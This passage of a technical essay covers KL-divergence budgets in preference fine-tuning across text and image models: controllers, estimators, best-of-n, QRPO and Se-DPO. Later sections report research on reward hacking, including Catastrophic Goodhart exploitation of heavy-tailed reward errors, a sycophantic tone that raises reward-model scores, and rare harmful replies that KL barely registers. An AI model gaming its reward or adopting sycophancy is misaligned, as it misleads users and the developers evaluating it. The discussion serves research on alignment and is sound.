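If the target is 8 nats and the measured KL is 10, the error is 0.25, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 7 nats, β falls by 1.25%. A tenfold change in β takes at least about 115 steps, so the starting value still matters in a short run. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats when training GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive tone. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the target allowed a third of a nat per token on average. Larger divergences gave higher rewards but less natural text.

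The controller assumes that raising β lowers the KL. In Kruzhilov's DPO runs, this held only for β above about 0.0025. If β starts below that value and the KL is under its target, the controller will lower β, which can reduce the KL further. The target may also be unreachable. In the yes-or-no example, the KL can't exceed 0.69 nats, so with a target of 1 nat the controller would keep lowering β indefinitely.

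Even an attainable KL target can hurt training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward for PPO with an adaptive controller began to fall midway through training, possibly because the controller raised β after the model overshot the target. This result comes from one seed of a 125-million-parameter model.

### Newer controllers

*Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) updates multipliers by addition. It keeps a diffusion model at least a set distance from the distributions it has to unlearn, and raises a multiplier when the corresponding distance is too small. For a ceiling on the distance from a reference model, the equivalent rule is

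new β = max(0, β + η × (measured KL − Δ))

where η is a step size. This rule can turn the penalty off when the model is comfortably within its budget, which the percentage rule can't do. But η has to change with the reward scale. If every reward becomes 100 times larger, η must too, whereas a 2% change in β means the same at any scale.

In principle, the model should reach its optimum at each value of β before β changes again, which takes a lot of compute. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) notes that some earlier constrained diffusion methods retrained the network for every new multiplier, whereas it trains one network on a range of multipliers, with the multiplier as an input. A similar network for KL budgets might let a developer choose the distance after training.

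Some methods adapt β without a target in nats. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how the model would behave if β were slightly smaller or larger, then keeps β or switches to one of those values for each preference pair. The average of the chosen values in the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. This removes some tuning, but the developer still doesn't know how far the model will move.

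Other controllers measure distance from a recent copy of the model. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) adapts β to keep each update near 0.02 nats from the previous policy in four simulated control tasks. The method controlled the KL nearly as well as an older method with a hard limit, using a seventh of the computation. However, it limits how far the model moves in each update, and the total distance can keep growing.

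Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, make the same point about video models. They think a fixed reference is too restrictive in a long run, so they replace it at regular intervals and also limit each step. Still, small steps can add up to a large distance. If a normal distribution shifts in the same direction for ten rounds of 1 nat each, it ends 100 nats from the start, because KL grows with the square of the shift.

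### What a budget depends on

A KL budget works as intended only if the KL is estimated accurately. AlpacaFarm, a software library for training chat models, estimated the KL from sampled tokens and replaced every negative log-ratio with zero (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*). This reduces noise but makes the estimate too high. If training raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 55%, the true KL is 0.005 nats, but the estimate averages 0.052, about ten times as much. If the probability rises to 90% instead, the true KL is 0.37 nats and the estimate averages 0.53. A controller using this estimate would hold the model much closer to its reference than the developer intended, especially when the budget is small.

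For flow models, *APEX* (2026) calculates the KL of a whole generation path by adding up the exact KL at each step. As with Flow-GRPO's penalty, the total depends on how much noise the sampler adds, so a KL budget for a flow model needs a stated noise level. It also needs to define whether the KL is summed or averaged over latent entries.

A budget can't correct a bad reward either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge", because the model still maximises the wrong quantity, just over a smaller set of possibilities. The paper also notes that some large reasoning models were trained successfully without a KL penalty. Where a program can check the answers, a large divergence may be harmless, and a budget carried over from chat training could limit the model's improvement unnecessarily.

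Sometimes another part of the training setup already limits how far the model moves from the reference. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, here about 0.2% of the total. Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate, which was 48.2% without it and 46.7% with the usual KL estimate. They suspect that LoRA kept the model close to the reference, but they lacked the hardware to test full training.

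### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A developer can describe a distance without a coefficient by comparing the trained model with best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model produces n outputs for a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A larger n gives higher rewards and moves the distribution of returned outputs further from the reference.

The divergence follows from the ranks. Let u be the share of reference outputs that score no higher than a given output. If no two outputs tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the reference model. The best of n has density n · u^(n−1), so its log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. The average of log u over the best of n is −1/n, and therefore

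KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound for language models, because they can produce the same output more than once. Researchers had long treated it as exact. The paper also proves that the best of n beats a single reference output at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| n | Maximum KL (nats) | Maximum win rate against the reference |
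|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

The bound is close to the actual KL when repeats are unlikely, as in long answers, but loose when a few outputs dominate. In the yes-or-no example at n = 16, the KL is 0.69 nats, while the bound is 1.84. The win rate is 75%, counting ties as half a win. Beirami and colleagues found that the bound was also far too high for Gemma 9B on questions such as the capital of France, even at n = 20. They propose an estimate that also uses the reference probability of the chosen output.

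The number n means the same thing for a paragraph, a picture or a song because the procedure needs only samples and a ranking, not a likelihood, a noise level or a token count. Any change to the reward that preserves the ranking leaves the selected outputs unchanged. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other divergences, and Beirami and colleagues note that its proof covers continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models. The bound still depends on the direction of the divergence, and for n = 16 it is 12.2 nats when the two models are exchanged.

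Two pictures are almost never identical, but they can tie in reward. If the reward only checks whether the lettering is correct and half of the reference model's pictures pass, the KL can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large n is.

To match a trained model to a value of n, a developer generates one output from the trained model and one from the reference model for each of many prompts, then counts how often the trained model's output scores higher. A win rate w corresponds to n = w/(1 − w), so 80% corresponds to the best of 4. This formula applies only if the same reward picks the best of the n samples and judges the comparison. To compare by human preference instead, the developer has to run best-of-n sampling. With 500 prompts and n = 64, this takes 32,000 outputs and as many reward scores, which is manageable for short text but requires a lot of compute for video.

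High values are also hard to tell apart. The expected win rates for n = 64 and n = 128 differ by only 0.8 percentage points, and the standard error from 500 comparisons is about 0.5 points.

Two models with the same win rate can be at different distances from the reference model. In examples from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n achieved close to the highest possible win rate for its KL. A trained model that wins 94% of comparisons but has moved 40 nats has therefore made many changes that weren't needed for its reward. Best-of-n would also need an impractically large n to match large distances. By the formula, 8 nats corresponds to n of about 8,000, and the 55 nats of Ahrabian and colleagues' DPO model to about 2 × 10^24. Under simplifying assumptions about long sequences, Yang and colleagues show that best-of-n with n = exp(Δ) approaches the optimal model for a budget of Δ nats, so n again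 grows exponentially with the distance.

### Rewards replaced by ranks

Training can use the same ranks that make n portable. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each output's reward with its rank u among reference outputs. Like QRPO, IPO rewards a probability of winning, but IPO learns from pairs of outputs and QRPO from single ones.

Before training, the reference model generates several outputs for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The rank of a training output is the share of these outputs that score no higher. QRPO then trains the model to match a definite log-ratio for every output:

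target log-ratio = u/β − log Z

Estimating Z from samples is hopeless for many rewards. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about 10^40 samples. But ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is exactly β · (exp(1/β) − 1). When β is small, the target simplifies to

target log-ratio ≈ log(1/β) − (1 − u)/β

At β = 0.1, the target is 2.3 nats for the best reference output and −2.7 nats for the median output, so the largest increase in probability is about tenfold. The KL of the optimal model is about log(1/β) − 1, whatever the original reward, which gives 1.3 nats at β = 0.1 and 3.6 nats at β = 0.01. If the reward is instead normally distributed and divided by its standard deviation, the variance formula gives a KL of 50 nats at β = 0.1.

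Matrenok and colleagues point out that β is comparable across domains when rewards are ranks, and that the optimal model is then close to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1. A developer who wants roughly the best of 16 samples would set β to about 0.067.

QRPO was tested on chat and code, with between 1 and 20 reference outputs per prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed an average of 32.7% of tests on LeetCode programming problems after QRPO training, compared with 30.2% after DPO. When trained on UltraFeedback, its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 49.8% with QRPO and 39.4% with DPO. With Mistral 7B on the same data, both methods scored 38.8%.

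Using more reference outputs helped when the training outputs came from the reference model, but made little difference when the training outputs came from a stronger model, because most of the stronger model's outputs already outranked the reference outputs. The best results overall came from training on the stronger model's outputs with a low β of 0.003.

Ranks discard the size of the differences between rewards. If sixteen pictures are almost equally good, their ranks still run from near 0 to 1, and training changes the model as strongly as if half of them were terrible. Rewards with only a few possible values need a different formula for Z, because their ranks aren't evenly spread. QRPO also needs each output's log-ratio, which a diffusion version would have to estimate from denoising errors, and the conversion from errors to nats would remain uncertain.

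### A learned scale for each prompt

Besides requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, Khorasani and colleagues learn a scale q for each prompt that is larger when preferences seem more uncertain. If m is the reward margin for a label of a given strength, their two losses apply −log σ to these scores:

advantage-only score = β × log-ratio gap / q − m

whole-residual score = (β × log-ratio gap − m) / q

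Suppose β is 0.1 and m is 1. The advantage-only score becomes positive at a gap of 20 nats when q is 2, and at 5 nats when q is 0.5. The whole-residual score becomes positive at 10 nats for both values of q, which only changes how strongly the loss responds on either side of that point.

Learning q is difficult because binary choices can't distinguish uncertainty from small reward differences. Doubling every reward difference and q together leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Known margins can help only if they are inconsistent with a fixed value for each answer. Suppose answer a beats b by a margin of 1, and b beats c by 1. If a beats c by 2, values of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c explain all three margins, and q remains undetermined even if we know the exact scores. If a beats c by only 1, no such values exist, and the scores determine q.

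Khorasani and colleagues fit one small network that predicts q from features of the prompt, because most prompts in their data have only one pair of answers. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. Each pilot then scores the pairs in the group it wasn't trained on. Training the pilots takes about as much compute as four extra full training runs. The fitted scale may reflect the pilots' errors as well as disagreement among people.

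With the learned scale and length normalisation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 68.0% of comparisons with a matched DPO model on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800, according to a reward model. However, q must lie between 0.5 and 2 and have a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts, so a β of 0.1 gives an effective coefficient β/q between 0.05 and 0.2. The method adjusts β between prompts, but the developer still has to choose its overall level, and the method can't convert a text coefficient into one for an image model.

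### Dividing the penalty among tokens

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) varies the coefficient within a response. A wrong date can decide a preference, while most filler words hardly affect it, so the method lets the model move further from the reference model at the tokens that matter. Each token has its own coefficient β_t and a credit c_t = β/β_t. The preference logit is the sum of c_t × β × log-ratio over the tokens of the preferred response, minus the same sum for the rejected one.

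Training starts with ordinary DPO, where every credit is 1. After this warm-up, a small network sets each token's credit based on the size of the token's current log-ratio and how uncertain the reference model was at that position. A large log-ratio suggests that the token matters, while high uncertainty suggests that the log-ratio is noisy. The method rescales the credits to average 1 over each response, which prevents the network from raising or lowering them all together.

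Suppose β is 0.1 and a response has two tokens with credits of 1.5 and 0.5. Their coefficients are then 0.067 and 0.2. If all the change happens at the first token, reaching a logit of 1 takes 6.7 nats instead of 10.

The method sets no ceiling on total KL, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as allocating KL budgets. Keeping the average credit at 1 also doesn't keep the average coefficient at β, since 0.067 and 0.2 average 0.133. The derivation is approximate, because the normalising terms at each token stop cancelling between two responses once their texts differ.

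The important tokens changed during training. Only about a third of the tokens in the top 20% by credit early in a run were still there at the end. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs labelled by a reward model called ArmoRM, the results were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed credits | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
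| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

On the first two benchmarks, updating the credits helped much more than keeping them fixed did. On MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, Se-DPO scored below even the untrained model's 7.9. The extra freedom may have improved some kinds of answers at the expense of others.

### Moving a recipe to another model

These methods still require trials, but together they suggest a way to keep them few and informative. Suppose a developer has a reinforcement learning recipe for a chat model with β = 0.05 and wants to reuse it with a different chat model, reward model and software library. The original run ended at a KL divergence of 12 nats, and its reward had a standard deviation of 1.2 over the reference model's outputs.

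1. **Match the reductions.** The old software summed the KL over tokens. The new one averages it over tokens but leaves the reward whole. If typical responses have 400 tokens, β becomes 0.05 × 400 = 20. If the new software divided the reward by length as well, β would stay at 0.05.
2. **Measure the reward spread.** The developer samples several outputs per prompt from the new reference model and scores them. If the standard deviation is 3.0, β rises by a factor of 3.0/1.2 = 2.5, to 50. GRPO already divides by the spread, so it doesn't need this step. DPO has no separate reward, so the developer should instead check how often repeated labels for the same pair agree.
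3. **Run short trials.** Values of 15, 50 and 150 cover a tenfold range. The trials should use the same prompts and learning rate, and continue until the KL begins to level off.
4. **Compare realised KL and held-out preference.** The developer generates new outputs, averages their full log-ratios without removing negative ones, and asks a judge that played no part in training to compare them with the reference model's outputs.

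Suppose the trials give these results:

| β | Realised KL (nats) | Held-out win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 66% |
| 50 | 19 | 71% |
| 150 | 7 | 65% |

Interpolating on a logarithmic scale suggests that a β of about 83 would give the old recipe's KL of 12 nats. The developer can run one more trial with that value and keep it if the win rate is close to 71%. If the win rate is clearly lower, the new reward probably remains reliable further from the reference, and a β of 50 is the better choice. If the KL had barely changed between β values of 15 and 150, the learning rate or the number of updates would be limiting how far the model moves from the reference, and changing β further would have little effect.

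Realised KL is useful even when two trials have similar win rates. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence on the new task's prompts predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. Their formula swaps the two models' positions in the KL, so its values aren't interchangeable with those of the usual KL. Estimating KL accurately takes enough samples. If the log-ratios of whole responses have a standard deviation of 9 nats, 500 responses give a standard error of about 0.4 nats.

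To move a recipe from text to images, the developer also has to convert denoising errors to nats for the new latent size and noise schedule, and measure the KL of both the old and new image runs at the same sampler noise. A target of 12 nats for text is only a rough guide for images, because a nat may not represent an equally large change in both. Starting from the win rate that best-of-n sampling would give, such as 80% for n = 4, is safer, with separate measures to check quality and variety afterward. Ziegler and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change the KL, so it is worth repeating the run at the final setting at least once.

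## Whether equal KL means equal change in text and images

Suppose that a developer has converted every coefficient correctly and can measure KL divergence exactly, and that an image model and a chat model both finish training 12 nats from their reference models. The two models have changed equally as measured by KL, but one's outputs may look the same as before while the other has become dangerous.

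### What a nat means for any kind of output

Any re-encoding that can be reversed exactly leaves KL the same, such as changing the range of pixel values or replacing each brightness with its logarithm. A lossy format such as JPEG can change KL, because it can turn two distinct pictures into one.

KL also adds up over independent parts, even when they belong to different modalities. If training moves a model's captions by 2 nats and its pictures by 3, and the model generates them independently, the pairs move by 5 nats. Many other measures don't add up this way. For example, total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same set of outputs, can't exceed 1 however many parts change.

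KL also has the same statistical meaning for text and images. Suppose someone receives a batch of outputs and must decide whether the trained model or the reference produced them. They start at even odds and, for each output, multiply the odds in favor of the trained model by p/q, where p is the output's probability under the trained model and q its probability under the reference. If the trained model produced the batch, the logarithm of the odds rises by the KL divergence per output, on average. At 0.1 nats per output, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 46 outputs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret KL this way in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, as the expected evidence that the new model chose the actions.

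There is some evidence that KL also predicts practical effects, such as how much a model forgets. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert reports for forgetting comes from a toy experiment in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. In language models, the R² was 0.71. The size of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation. Neither study covers image generators.

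### An invisible change and a harmful one

In the earlier example, shifting each of the 65,536 entries of SDXL's latent by 0.01 standard deviations gave a KL of 3.3 nats. The picture may look the same to a person, but the sum of all the entries shifts by 2.56 times its own standard deviation. A program that checks this sum can therefore tell a shifted latent from an unshifted one about 90% of the time.

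Now take a chat model that gives a particular harmful reply once in a million answers. Training raises this to one in a hundred and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The KL is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.082 nats

This KL is 40 times smaller than the KL for the latent shift, although the harmful reply has become 10,000 times as common. A tester who reads 50 answers has a 60% chance of missing it. Averaging KL over prompts can make a harmful change look smaller still. If the model always gives the harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand, the KL is 13.8 nats on that prompt but 0.014 on average.

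Either example could occur in the other modality. An image model can start producing a rare harmful picture with the same KL of 0.08 nats, and small changes at each of 3,000 tokens can add up to several nats without a reader noticing. But slight changes spread over the whole output can more easily make up most of the total KL for images, because image latents are so large.

With continuous outputs, the same shift also produces a larger KL when the reference distribution is narrower. For Gaussians, halving the standard deviation quadruples the KL. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by holding a reference policy's average actions fixed and changing only the variance. As the variance shrank, the KL terms and gradients exploded and training became unstable.

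KL also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. *GARDO* (2025) points out that when two pictures are equally likely under an image model's reference, only the reward determines which one becomes more common. If the reward ranks them wrongly, the penalty doesn't correct the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that adopts a sycophantic tone, which raises its score from the reward model but increases KL only slightly.

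A small KL from the reference doesn't guarantee a small KL from the people whose behaviour the reference imitates. Suppose those people would never give the harmful reply, but the reference assigns it one chance in a million because its training data can't rule it out. The trained model's KL is 0.08 nats from the reference but infinite from the people. Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which real networks only approximate. If a short program can describe both the reward and a new situation, a policy can earn almost the maximum reward in that situation at a small KL from the imitator, however safe the imitated people are.

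### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how little KL a model may need to exploit a faulty reward. They treat the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. Their main theorem concerns rewards with a heavy tail, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution:

exp(s · x) · P(reward > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

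If the reward has a heavy tail and a finite average over the reference model's outputs, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some model has an average reward above M and a KL below ε. The version for language models also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof picks a very high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL shrinks towards zero as t grows. For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t³. With c = 10, the results are:

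| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-18 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require 112.5 nats. The formula for the optimum also fails for heavy-tailed rewards, because Z, the reference model's average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β.

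Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality has a light tail, a small KL can improve it only slightly. A model can therefore get a very large reward at almost no KL while its outputs are no better than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the errors instead have a light tail and are independent of quality, and quality has a light tail but no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises quality without limit.

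The theorem shows only that these models exist, and training may not find them. It also doesn't apply to rewards with a maximum, such as pass-or-fail checks or the ranks in QRPO. When Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for nonsense text with a high reward. The reference model almost never produces the best string they found, so using it in 1% of answers would require a KL of 13.35 nats, and would raise the average reward by only 0.026.

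Over-optimisation still occurs with light-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors and quality are probably not independent in practice. They did not test image rewards, but their theorem depends only on how rewards are distributed, so it also applies to images. Two models at the same KL could differ greatly in how far they exploit their rewards if one reward has a heavier tail.

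### Paths, pictures and features

Let f(y) be anything that a program can compute from an output y, such as the main colour of a picture. By the chain rule,

KL over outputs = KL over f(y) + average KL among outputs with the same f(y)

The last term is never negative, so the KL over a feature is at most the KL over whole outputs. This is the data-processing inequality. It also covers the earlier bound for diffusion models, because a finished picture is the last point of its denoising path:

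KL over features ≤ KL over finished pictures ≤ KL over denoising paths

Suppose a reference model produces pictures of red cats, blue cats, red dogs and blue dogs equally often, and reaches each picture by one of two equally likely paths. After training, 90% of the pictures show red animals and the model always takes the first path, but cats and dogs remain equally common.

| What the KL compares | KL (nats) |
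|---|---|
| Animal | 0 |
| Colour | 0.37 |
| Finished picture | 0.37 |
| Denoising path | 1.06 |

Penalties for diffusion and flow models usually apply to paths, while penalties for ordinary language models apply to the finished text. If both kinds of model are 1 nat from their references by these measures, the text has moved by 1 nat and the pictures by at most 1. (Diffusion-DPO's difference of ELBOs doesn't guarantee even that limit.)

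The contrast is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning before a short answer. If users read only the answer, the reasoning is like an image model's denoising path, and the KL over the whole response can be much larger than the KL over the answers.

The inequality also limits how common any single kind of output can become. If the reference produces it with probability q and the trained model with probability α, then

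α · ln(α/q) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL

If the reference model produces a certain kind of output once in a million samples, a tuned model with a KL of 1 nat from the reference can produce it at most about 9.5% of the time, and one with a KL of 10 nats at most 76%. These limits are the same for text, images and sound, so a KL budget does provide one guarantee that carries over between modalities. But the guarantee is weak for the many preference-trained models that move 10 nats or more from the reference.

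### Other ways to measure change

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, given a distance between each pair of outputs. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) motivates it with a question about a picture of a small cat. The reference model would answer "cat", but one trained model answers "kitten" and another answers "table". If the reference gave "kitten" and "table" the same small probability, the KL is the same for both trained models. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for "kitten" if the distances between outputs reflect meaning.

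Na and colleagues penalized the Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions, measuring how far apart two tokens are by the distance between the reference model's numerical representations of them. They trained Gemma 2B with this penalty and with a KL penalty, then had GPT-4 compare the results. The Wasserstein version beat the KL version in 61% of comparisons on summaries and 62% on dialogues, but in only 53% on summaries by the larger Gemma 7B. The researchers still had to tune β for each penalty.

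It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from accounting for meaning. During training on summaries, the KL and Wasserstein penalties had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. Both correlated only weakly with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. On summaries, the correlations were 0.17 for KL and 0.22 for Wasserstein, and on dialogues they were 0.02 and 0.17.

Unlike KL, Wasserstein distance can change when the same data are re-encoded. If it is computed from ordinary geometric distances between images, storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes it 255 times larger. DiverseGRPO (Liu et al.) uses a distance that likewise depends on how the encoder scales its latents. Someone therefore has to choose how to measure distance between samples, and there is no natural way to decide how much change in pixels equals a given change in words.

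Wasserstein distance doesn't solve the problem of the rare harmful reply either. If the distance between any two replies is at most 1, shifting 1% of the answers to a harmful reply adds at most 0.01 to the Wasserstein distance, whether the reference gave that reply once in a million answers or never. Total variation is the special case in which any two different replies are at distance 1. Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting total variation works much worse than limiting KL, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

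Distances based on perceptual features are better at handling changes that people can't see. DreamSim, for example, is a network trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures look. A distance based on its features should ignore those invisible changes, but it also misses any important change that the features don't capture. Developers have to choose the features, and they need a different network for text, which would measure distance in different units.

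The rate at which people prefer a model's outputs to the reference model's can be measured in any modality and doesn't depend on encoding, sampler noise or length. But it measures improvement rather than distance, so a model that has changed completely can still win half its comparisons. Preference rates for separate parts of an output also can't be added to get the rate for the whole. The developer has to choose the judges and what to ask them. If a harmful reply appears in 1% of the comparisons, and judges always reject it but are otherwise evenly split, the rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Detecting that reliably would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

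The table applies each measure to the two examples.

| Measure | Latent shift | Harmful reply in 1% of answers | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 3.3 nats | 0.08 nats | Nothing |
| Total variation | 0.80 | 0.01 | Nothing |
| Wasserstein | 2.56, with a geometric cost | At most 0.01, if no replacement costs more than 1 | The cost |
| KL over perceptual or semantic features | Near 0 if the shift is invisible | At most 0.08 nats | The features |
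| Human preference rate | About 50% if the shift is invisible | 49.5% | The judges and the question |

None of these measures is both small for the invisible shift and large for the harmful reply. Developers who worry about rare harmful outputs have to test for them directly.

### Predicting over-optimisation

KL alone doesn't determine when over-optimisation begins, though researchers often plot one against the other. Lambert notes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, although training may take longer to reach that KL. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties with a method that keeps a language model to the kinds of responses its reward model scores reliably. That method avoided over-optimisation even at KL values larger than those at which the KL-penalised models over-optimised.

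Distances in a reward model's internal features may give a clearer warning of reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared three such distances on ordinary and hacked responses. Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations, clearly separated the hacked responses, but straight-line and cosine distance did not. Mahalanobis distance is closely related to KL, because for two normal distributions with the same spread and correlations, KL is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means. Choosing the right features may therefore matter more here than replacing KL.

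For images, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested KL as an alarm for reward hacking. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four rewards, and human experts judged that one of them, HPS, caused hacking from step 200. The researchers report a separate KL for each reward, so they probably compared distributions of scores and not of whole pictures. For one prompt, with 50 images at each step, the values were:

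| Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

KL rose sharply for all four rewards when the hacking began, so the rise couldn't be used to identify the cause. At step 300, KL was back near or below its starting level, although the hacking continued. KL also varied widely between prompts. A fixed KL threshold would have been unreliable, though 50 images is a small sample for estimating KL.

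A KL penalty can still help image models. *iADD* (2026) found that the penalty reduced reward hacking, but that its own method without the penalty balanced reward and diversity better. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found in UniGRPO that a penalty on velocity worked better than KL.

None of these studies trains a text model and an image model to the same KL and asks people how much each has changed. A study could do this by showing people single outputs and having them guess whether each came from the trained model or the reference. If they guess "trained model" for 60% of the trained model's outputs and 40% of the reference's, the KL between the two sets of guesses is 0.08 nats. By the data-processing inequality, this can't exceed the KL between the models' outputs. It would measure in nats how much change people can notice in text or in images, although the result would depend on who the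 people are and how closely they look.
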